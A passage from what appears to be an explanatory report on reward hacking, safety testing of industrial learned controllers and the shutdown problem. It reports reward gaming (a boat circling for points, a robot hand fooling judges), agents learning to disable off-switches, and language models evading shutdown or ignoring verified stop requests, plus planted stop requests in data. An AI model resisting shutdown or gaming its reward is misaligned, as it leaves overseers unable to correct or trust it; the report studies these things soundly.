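Pan and colleagues judged each detector by how often it gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A detector based on the average Hellinger distance reached 88.9 percent in a traffic bottleneck but only 55.4 percent on the car that never merged. Another, based on the range of distances during a run, scored 71.4 percent on the merging car and 57.1 percent on the proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector scored below 60 percent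 on at least one task. Because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, even the higher scores are rough estimates.

These detectors measure how unusual a policy is, not how bad it is, so a policy that merged better than the trusted one would also look unusual. Pan and colleagues also point out that if engineers reward an agent for passing the detector, the agent may learn to exploit the detector as well.

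### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and K(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

K(π′) > K(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

In words, some change of policy, such as switching from merging to stopping, raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no change between policies in the set does this, the rewards are *unhackable*.

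For the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, this leaves almost no useful proxies. Two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them rates every policy equally. A small example illustrates why random choice makes the condition so strict:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
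| C | 10 | 10 |
| Half A, half C | 5 | 5 |

Both rewards rank C above B and B above A, so they are unhackable on these three policies. But a stochastic policy can achieve the average of A's and C's returns. Switching from that policy to B raises the proxy return from 5 to 9 and lowers the true return from 5 to 1. Such reversals are impossible only if the difference in proxy return between any two policies is the same positive multiple of the difference in true return.

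The result is that a harmful change exists, but training may never find it. Four of the nine flawed rewards in Pan and colleagues' study caused no fall in the true reward as networks grew. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan object that the definition is too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that works for it. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. They therefore call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the states and actions that a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving, visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

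This helps explain an apparent disagreement about the merging car. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. The correlation depends on which situations a policy produces. Human drivers seldom park on a ramp, so data from their driving contains little evidence of how average speed relates to the true reward when a car does.

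The remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. The reasoning can be put briefly. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

proxy = r × true + √(1 − r²) × error

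where the error averages 0 under the base policy. Under a new policy the average error can be larger, but only as far as the new policy visits different states and actions. If m and m′ are the shares of time that the old and new policies spend on each combination of state and action, the average error is at most √D, where

D = Σ (m′ − m)² / m

This quantity is the *chi-squared divergence*. Rearranging gives

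true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √D) / r

Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 1 and D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the proxy rises by 2 but D is 16, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the true reward may fall even though the proxy rises twice as much.

Suppose a merging car is stationary 1 percent of the time under the base policy. A policy that keeps it stationary 2 percent of the time has a D of about 0.01, but one that never moves it has a D of 99. At a D of 99, the proxy would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true improvement. Penalizing D lets the agent try small changes but strongly discourages it from parking permanently.

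Companies that train language models from human ratings already use a similar penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the time spent in each situation instead. A driver who takes one wrong exit makes nearly the same decisions as before but ends up somewhere else, and a comparison of actions could miss this. In their experiments, which included the traffic simulator, penalties based on situations gave better true rewards in every environment, while those based on actions were difficult to tune in some.

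The method needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and the strength of the penalty depends on a correlation that nobody can calculate without measuring the true reward. The penalty also restricts good changes. D is infinite for any policy that reaches a situation the base policy never visits, whether that situation is a car parked on a ramp or a better way to merge. Constraints avoid that problem, but Laidlaw and colleagues observe that they move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. BCOOLER's engineers ran into this with their 83 limits.

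### Firsthand accounts from researchers

In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour, many reported by the researchers who saw it. They distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment. The grid controller that prevented simulated attacks by keeping lines disconnected exploited a flaw in the environment. Engineers usually fix a bad reward by rewriting it and a bad environment by repairing the simulator, though the distinction is not sharp.

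In one of the older cases, an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The reward for hitting targets might have worked if the targets had not reappeared, so people can't judge a reward without considering the environment.

A similar problem occurred in *StarCraft II*, where researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of winning the battle. After the researchers corrected this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

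Human judges can be fooled too. In another experiment, people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the clip in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Similarly, a person who watches traffic through a camera on a short stretch of road can't see a queue outside the picture.

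The collection shows how such failures happen but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues selected the cases for being surprising. Some of the cases are successes, such as AlphaGo's unexpected 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The search that finds loopholes also finds strategies that experts have missed, and an agent kept very close to human play would have been less likely to make that move.

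### From simulated traffic to real roads

The merging experiment is strong evidence that average speed is a bad reward, but weak evidence about what an automated car would do on a real ramp. The simulated car had no driver to press the accelerator and no impatient drivers behind it. The cars on Interstate 24 had drivers and a minimum speed setting, so the same policy could not have kept them stopped for long.

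Simulations can also miss problems that appear on the road. In Lichtlé and colleagues' tests, adding lane changes reduced the improvement on one drive from 17 to 8 percent but increased it on two others. A model calibrated on one highway may not predict whether lane changes will increase or reduce the improvement on another.

Researchers can prepare agents for some of these differences by varying the simulator. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) includes a traffic-smoothing task in which the car's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip can vary. Engineers can measure these physical properties, but it is harder to measure in advance how other drivers will respond to an unfamiliar kind of car. The recordings used to build the Interstate 24 simulator were made before the 100-car test, so they include no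 drivers who had learned that some cars leave a convenient gap.

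## Chemical plants, water treatment and fusion plasma

The drivers on Interstate 24 could brake at once, but learned controllers in industry often leave people with less to do. One has run part of a Japanese chemical plant for weeks without anyone approving its actions, another adjusts chemical doses at a Canadian town's water plant, and a third has held fusion plasma in place with 10,000 commands a second. People who can't correct such a system in time have to find its hazards before they switch it on.

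### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column must stay near a set level or the product's quality suffers. The column runs on waste heat topped up with steam, which costs money, and sudden rain or snow disturbs the process. Ordinary automatic control could not handle these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

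Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, describes how it and the plant's owner gave this job to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent chose the valve settings themselves, whereas BCOOLER mostly chose setpoints for other equipment to hold. Yokogawa's agent learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. The team then checked how it would have handled problems in past records, and asked veteran operators to judge its choices on live data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the agent's values by hand for a time before it took direct control.

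In its announcements, Yokogawa lists the aims (keeping the level steady, making good product and using as much waste heat as possible) but doesn't give the reward formula. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute helped develop the algorithm, calls reward design the key to the method and credits the process knowledge built into it. Without the formula, outsiders can't tell what the agent would give up if keeping the level steady required more steam.

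The agent controlled the valves for 840 hours from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the product met its standards throughout. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant formally adopted the agent after nearly a year of trials, and that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to hold the liquid level. It compares the agent with the operators' past practice, so it is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's comparison of alternating days.

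Yokogawa describes a policy that engineers trained, tested and revised, rather than one that kept learning while it controlled the column. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the same model stayed in use after maintenance work changed the plant, and presented this as proof of robustness. But it later said that a new, more stable version replaced the model in April 2022, after that maintenance. If the later account is right, the year of operation is weaker evidence of how well a fixed policy copes with a modified plant.

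The plant kept its emergency shutoff devices and its *interlocks*, which are automatic rules that block an action or shut equipment down under specified conditions. Operators could also stop the agent and return to normal control. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. The agent was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they couldn't easily tell whether it had made a mistake or discovered something useful. Plant staff now put the agent's reliability at 100 percent, which could make future operators slower to intervene.

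Returning to normal control also means that operators must control the two valves manually, because the older automation had failed there. The plant's head of production technology cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for using AI. Yokogawa counts the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit. It probably does prevent some errors, but operators who seldom practise will be a weaker backup.

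### Water treatment in Drayton Valley

Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, takes its drinking water from a river. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. According to Alberta Innovates, which funded a pilot system at the plant, a wrong dose can clog the filters, which are expensive to clean and replace. The agent in the pilot adjusted the coagulant dose, the pumping and the cleaning cycles to try to use less water, energy and chemicals. CIFAR's *Artificial intelligence (AI) provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water* (2021) reports that the team trained the agent with policy-gradient methods.

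The research behind the project supports using agents that keep learning after installation. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of prediction at a real drinking-water plant, describes sensor data that is noisy, often incomplete and only partly informative about the plant's state. The paper calls learning in deployment critical for making decisions with such data.

RL Core, a company founded by two of the researchers, now supplies the town's system. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that chemical costs fell by 13 percent and that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* adds that the plant wasted 15 percent less water on backwashing (flushing the filters in reverse) and that the method needs no costly simulation. The dosing results compare the agent's dosing with the operators'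 own. Cleaner river water during the agent's runs would also have lowered the dose, so how much the agent contributed is uncertain.

The agent changes setpoints without approval, but only within ranges operators choose. In Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), RL Core engineer Revan MacQueen describes agreeing on hard limits with operators before launch, for quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds, and says that operators always remain in control. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* that the software runs on servers at the plant.

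A fixed range rules out extreme doses, but it still allows doses that are wrong for that day's water. Suppose operators allow 20 to 60 milligrams per litre. On a clear day 20 may be plenty, while after a storm the water may need 50. The agent could give 20 on both days without breaking a limit. To prevent that, the lower limit would have to rise with the measured cloudiness of the water, so the limit would depend on the cloudiness sensor.

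In June 2026 RL Core launched RL Tune, a product for water plants in general. The company's *RL Tune* says that the product learns continuously within limits set by the plant, and WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that operators keep manual control. Continued learning helps an agent adapt to ageing equipment and changing water, but the policy in use next year may not be the one that people tested. Suppose a lower dose saves money today but clogs a filter weeks later. An agent that gives too little weight to later costs could move towards the lowest dose it is allowed, which would at first look like an improvement.

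### Magnetic coils at 10,000 decisions a second

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A tall plasma holds its heat better than a round one but is unstable, because any small movement up or down grows. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. In their most unstable example, an uncorrected displacement would have grown about 2.7-fold every 0.7 milliseconds.

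Engineers usually control such a plasma with precomputed coil currents and several PID controllers, which they must redesign for each new shape. Degrave and colleagues used a single neural network instead. Every 0.1 milliseconds, it took in 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the targets for that moment, and set the voltages of 19 coils. The network had to be small because it had only half of that time to calculate. A second network, which estimated future reward during training, could be more complex because it never ran on the machine.

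The policy learned in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running at once for one to three days. The team used domain randomisation, varying the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between runs. They also ended a run with a large penalty whenever the plasma broke an operating limit or entered a region where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, so the policy learned to avoid both.

The reward scored each objective, such as the plasma's current or shape, from 0 to 1 and then combined the scores. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one of the formulas for doing so:

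R = Σ w x e^(αx) / Σ w e^(αx)

Here x is the score on one objective, w is its weight, and α is zero or negative. Suppose two equally weighted objectives score 0.9 and 0.3. With α = 0 the reward is their average, 0.6. With α = −5 it is 0.33, close to the lower score, so the agent gains little by improving on the objective it already does well on. A plain average lets high scores offset low ones, which is how a stopped car could raise the average speed on a simulated highway.

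In a one-second test, the policy kept the plasma's current within 0.62 kiloamperes of its target on average and its boundary within 0.75 centimetres, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another test, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. When the team asked only for a steady position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. The researchers welcomed this, but it would have been a failure if the experiment had needed a tall plasma and the reward had not included height.

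The policy did not learn while it ran. Tracey and colleagues point out that the controller doesn't compute the reward during operation, so a falling reward can't serve as an alarm. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies were trained to avoid disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma) but are not guaranteed to do so. For a machine that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

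### Fusion controllers in 2026

Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, rule out trial and error on a real tokamak because it is dangerous and expensive. They trained a model of the plasma on about 16,000 past experiments at the American tokamak DIII-D, trained a policy inside that model, and then ran the policy on DIII-D.

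In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) controlled only the height of the plasma. The agent's reward at each step was the reduction in the plasma's distance from its target height. The agent can't increase its total reward by letting the plasma drift and then bringing it back, because it loses at least as much reward when the plasma moves away as it gains when the plasma returns. The *StarCraft* agents that let enemy shields recover lost no reward for doing so.

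In seven experiments the EXL-50U policy was about as accurate as the usual PID controller, typically within 1 to 5 millimetres, and used less coil voltage. It was active only during a preset window, with the ordinary system in control before and after. In one experiment it held the plasma steady for 100 milliseconds. The plasma's current then began to fall, conditions no longer matched the policy's model, and the plasma drifted and oscillated. The policy remained active for another 100 milliseconds because the window had not ended. Google's data centres, by contrast, handed control back when monitoring detected a breach.

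### Whether a person could step in

An override works only if someone can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is irreversible. On TCV that is impossible, because the controller sends 2,500 commands in the quarter of a second a person might take to react. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) also notes that plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds. People can still study each experiment afterwards and change the reward or the limits before the next one, but a power station that ran continuously would give them fewer chances to do this.

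PID controllers already acted too fast for anyone to supervise, so reinforcement learning did not remove a human from this control loop. But PID controllers, like the grid's protection equipment, are easier to predict than a neural network.

There is plenty of time to act at a water plant, but too low a chemical dose, like a pump left idle while electricity is cheap, may not trigger an alarm until the damage is done. Alarms and fallbacks help only if engineers identified the early signs of trouble before the agent started work.

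### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating such problems, developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when no component breaks. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, set it out in five steps. Here is how engineers might apply them to a coagulant agent:

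1. *Define the purpose.* The loss to prevent is illness in the town. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to that loss, is cloudy water leaving the plant.
2. *Model the control structure.* Operators set the agent's range, the agent sets the dose, a pump delivers it, and sensors report back to both the agent and the operators.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* The agent might fail to raise the dose when the river turns muddy, raise it when the water is clear, raise it too late, or lower it again too soon.
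4. *Identify loss scenarios.* Engineers ask why each of these might happen. Dirt on a sensor could make muddy water look clear, for instance, or an operator might have narrowed the range the day before.
5. *Derive safety requirements.* The agent may lower the dose only when two sensors agree, say, and must alert an operator when it reaches the edge of its range.

The result can also supply a shield with its list of bad states.

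The fourth step is the hard one to apply to a learned policy. An engineer can read a written rule, such as one that raises the dose when the water exceeds a certain cloudiness, and ask when it would be wrong. A neural network's decision depends on thousands of weights, and Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that examining every combination of state and action quickly becomes unmanageable.

Analysts have applied STPA to learned systems anyway. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks for about six months to complete two analyses of a reinforcement learning controller for insulin. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to the data and development process behind a model, and to the separate layers of its network. Thomas (2024) examined trained agents that fly an unmanned aircraft. The agents disable themselves if they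 exceed set limits, and a remote pilot can disable them at any time.

### How RL-STPA tests a policy

RL-STPA replaces much of the reasoning about causes with experiments. Engineers train the policy on the whole task but divide it into phases for analysis, and define unsafe actions for each phase. They then run the policy in simulation while adding sensor noise, delays, actuator faults or bad weather, and look for patterns in the failures. They use the results to set operating limits, revise the reward or train the policy further, and then repeat the tests.

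Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to cross a forest. They divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported 20 runs for each of several versions of the obstacle phase:

| Obstacle | Wind | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | none | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
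| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | none | 90% |

The drone often steered too weakly to clear the obstacle, and in wind it sometimes steered too hard. To correct this, the team added training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. *RL-STPA* does not report the outcome, but according to the team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), training with wind raised the success rate from 55 to 95 percent. The slides call the 55 percent condition "heavy wind", but the paper calls 9 metres per second "medium" and 18 "heavy", so the improvement probably doesn't apply to the strongest wind tested.

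The collapse in strong wind is too large to be chance, and an engineer who tested only in calm air would have missed it. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. With three trees, two of 20 runs failed, which could be chance, and even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the original policy is safe in conditions close to those it was trained in, including wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, because at that wind speed one run in 20 failed at a single tree. If the risks were independent, a flight past ten such trees would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres the team had set as a safety constraint. According to the slides, it kept its distance in that test, which contradicts the paper.

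### What the tests leave out

The published drone results vary wind and obstacles separately, so they don't show how a drone performs around three trees in a gale. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions at five levels each make almost 10 million combinations, or 195 million simulated flights at 20 runs per combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases, that it finds correlations more readily than causes, and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator can't reproduce.

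Dividing a task into phases helps engineers decide where to look for poor performance. On EXL-50U, it would have separated the steady period from the fall in current, when the policy did worse. A distillation column that runs all year has less obvious phases, but start-up, cold weather and the weeks after maintenance are sensible candidates.

The people around the agent are harder to test. Thomas's control diagram includes the remote operator and the operator's understanding of the situation. RL-STPA replaces the control structure of ordinary STPA with phases of the mission, so engineers who rely on RL-STPA alone could overlook, for example, an operator who phones a colleague before pressing the stop button.

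Test results also apply only to the policy that was tested. The TCV and EXL-50U policies were frozen, so the network tested before an experiment was the same one that later controlled the coils. If an agent keeps learning, engineers must repeat the tests as its policy changes or rely on limits that hold whatever it learns.

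## Whether a learning agent will accept being interrupted

Operators in Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres could take control back from the agent at any time. If an agent keeps learning while it works, those interventions become part of its training data. When an intervention lowers the agent's return, training discourages the actions that led up to it and favours behaviour that avoids it. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of a stop button.

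### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The reward was right for the job and the interventions were sensible, but together they led the robot to avoid the place where people intervene. If the robot could disable its shutdown button, it might learn to do so for the same reason.

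Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data, an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if operators stop a water-treatment agent only when its doses go wrong, deleting those runs removes the records of what bad doses do.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour. When interrupted, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as "stand still", and the learning algorithm records standing still as the action taken. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

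Q-learning meets this definition, but a closely related algorithm called Sarsa does not. They differ in the target towards which they move the estimate for the last action:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Suppose that γ is 0.9, that each job ends the run, and that the robot already has correct estimates for its outdoor actions, 1 for carrying a box and 0 for standing still. Going outside earns nothing in itself, so its target depends on what comes next:

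| Algorithm | Target on a dry day | Target when a person stops the robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Q-learning bases its learning target on the best action available outdoors, even if the operator prevented it, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken, even if the operator forced it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to the target, which during an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

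"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every algorithm can easily be made safe to interrupt, and lists methods that adjust a policy directly as a doubtful case. These include the policy-gradient methods behind the pilot agent at Drayton Valley's water plant. BCOOLER, the cooling agent, learned the value of the control policy then in use, much as Sarsa does. Its engineers had practical reasons to avoid Q-learning, the algorithm with the guarantee of safe interruptibility.

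### Why some presses must fail

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, as the original convergence proof did. If people always stop the robot in some state, it never tries anything else there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some button presses have no effect, and require the share of presses that work to rise towards 100 percent.

In one of their schedules, an agent that has visited a state n times explores there with probability 1/√n, and a press of the interrupt button fails with probability 1/√n. After 100 visits one press in ten fails, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. The chance that the agent explores and is free to act is at least 1/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops learning about that state.

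No plant would install a stop button that fails one time in ten, even if the failures let a learning agent find out what happens when it isn't interrupted. The agent needs such failures only where people intervene every time. A robot stopped on half its trips can learn from the other half, even if the button always works. Operators who always intervene in a situation probably don't want the agent to experiment there.

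### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested interruptibility in a small simulated warehouse in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, and each step costs 1. Half the time, a tile in the corridor freezes the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the freezing by taking a detour to a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) puts the direct route at 8 steps and the detour at 12.

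| Route | Return if not frozen | Return if frozen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Detour to the button | 38 | cannot happen | 38 |

The reward strongly favours disabling the interruption. A safely interruptible agent would compare only the reward of 42 for going straight through the corridor with the 38 for disabling the interruption first, and so would go straight through.

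Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each, with 20 random starting points. A2C, an actor-critic method that learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network, did not learn to use it. Rainbow's result matches the theory, although the proof covers only agents that use lookup tables.

Rainbow's result depended on which move it learned from. When the tile froze the agent, the simulator replaced the agent's chosen move with another. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move carried out, not the one it had proposed. Otherwise the agent would have learned that its own choice leads to being stuck. A plant's engineers would face the same issue if their log recorded the agent's command but not the operator's replacement.

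### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is correct and teaches the agent to disregard interventions. But people often press a stop button because the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, in which case the press provides information the agent should use. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that uses this information.

The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is not sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

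- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge blocks the action whenever it is bad.
- If the judge errs with probability p, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

Deferring beats acting when 6 − 10p is greater than 2, that is, when p is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

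The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. With these payoffs, a robot that favours acting will defer only if the person's chance of error is smaller than its own. Here is how its choice changes with its confidence when the person errs 10 percent of the time:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | defer |
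| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | either |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | act |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes its reward as given, so it belongs below the last row. The pump agent whose reward omitted the town's water supply would have had no reason to ask anyone.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

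### Mistaken priors

The robot's confidence comes from its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and designers can choose the wrong prior. If the action has a 60 percent chance of being good but the robot's prior is 99 percent, the robot acts at once and gains 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5.

One reply is that a request to stop is itself evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent asked to stop should think it more likely that continuing will end badly, especially if people can express how worried they are. In the example, a robot that starts at 60 percent and then sees the person press the button should lower its estimate to

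(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14 percent

and stop willingly. But a robot that starts at 99 percent lowers its estimate only to 92 percent. By its own calculation, the person has probably made a mistake. The reply works for moderate errors in the prior and fails for large ones, which are the ones that make an off switch most necessary.

Designers could make the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information, and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only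 if it is uncertain, but leaves open whether designers can build priors that favour deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also optimistically assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In a water plant, an operator could easily miss an expensive mistake, such as a dose that clogs the filters weeks later.

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grids to collect as much as they could in whatever time they had, without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this indifference wastes opportunities. If pressing a button would extend a run and let the agent collect a second coin, an indifferent agent presses it only some of the time.

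### Language models that are told to stop

A *language-model agent* works towards a goal by issuing commands and reading their results. It usually receives a stop request as text, and the interruption doesn't immediately retrain it, so whether it complies depends on its earlier training and its other instructions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that more training from human feedback strengthened models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. That finding came from questionnaires, but later experiments gave models the opportunity to act to avoid shutdown.

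Thorstad describes the best-known of these, in which Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message announced that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got past the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites rates of up to 97 percent for some models in the same study, even with explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

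Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, attribute the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, but not clearly told how to allow a shutdown. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them.

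That is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, because a model with such a drive should resist more when threatened with replacement. But a model without one could still resist interruption to finish its task, just as the warehouse robot avoided interruptions only because they reduced its reward for its work. A stop command that works only when carefully worded is also a poor safeguard in an emergency.

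Thorstad adds that the experiment covered one harmless task and that most of the resistance remaining after clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are fair reasons not to extrapolate to catastrophes, but the differences between models still matter to an operator choosing one.

### Requests that the agent can verify

An agent may also have a good reason to ignore a stop request, since an impostor could have sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a way to check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. It inserted six kinds of request at various points in recorded software tasks, for 63,000 tests in total. Models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

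They also ran tests without any means of verification, and others in which they planted an unauthorised stop request in data that the agent read. In that last test, stopping was the mistake. The results for one set of command-line tasks show the trade-off:

| Model | Did not stop, could verify | Did not stop, could not verify | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
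| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without verification, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests to stop, but planted requests also stopped it easily. Fable 5 was hard to fool but ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests. With verification, Fable 5 ignored none of them. Much of the apparent resistance in such tests may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking.

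In sessions recorded from real developers, 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the agent had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. Some agents said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Kimi K3 received a warning about its computing budget with an instruction to stop, and took it as a reason to hurry.

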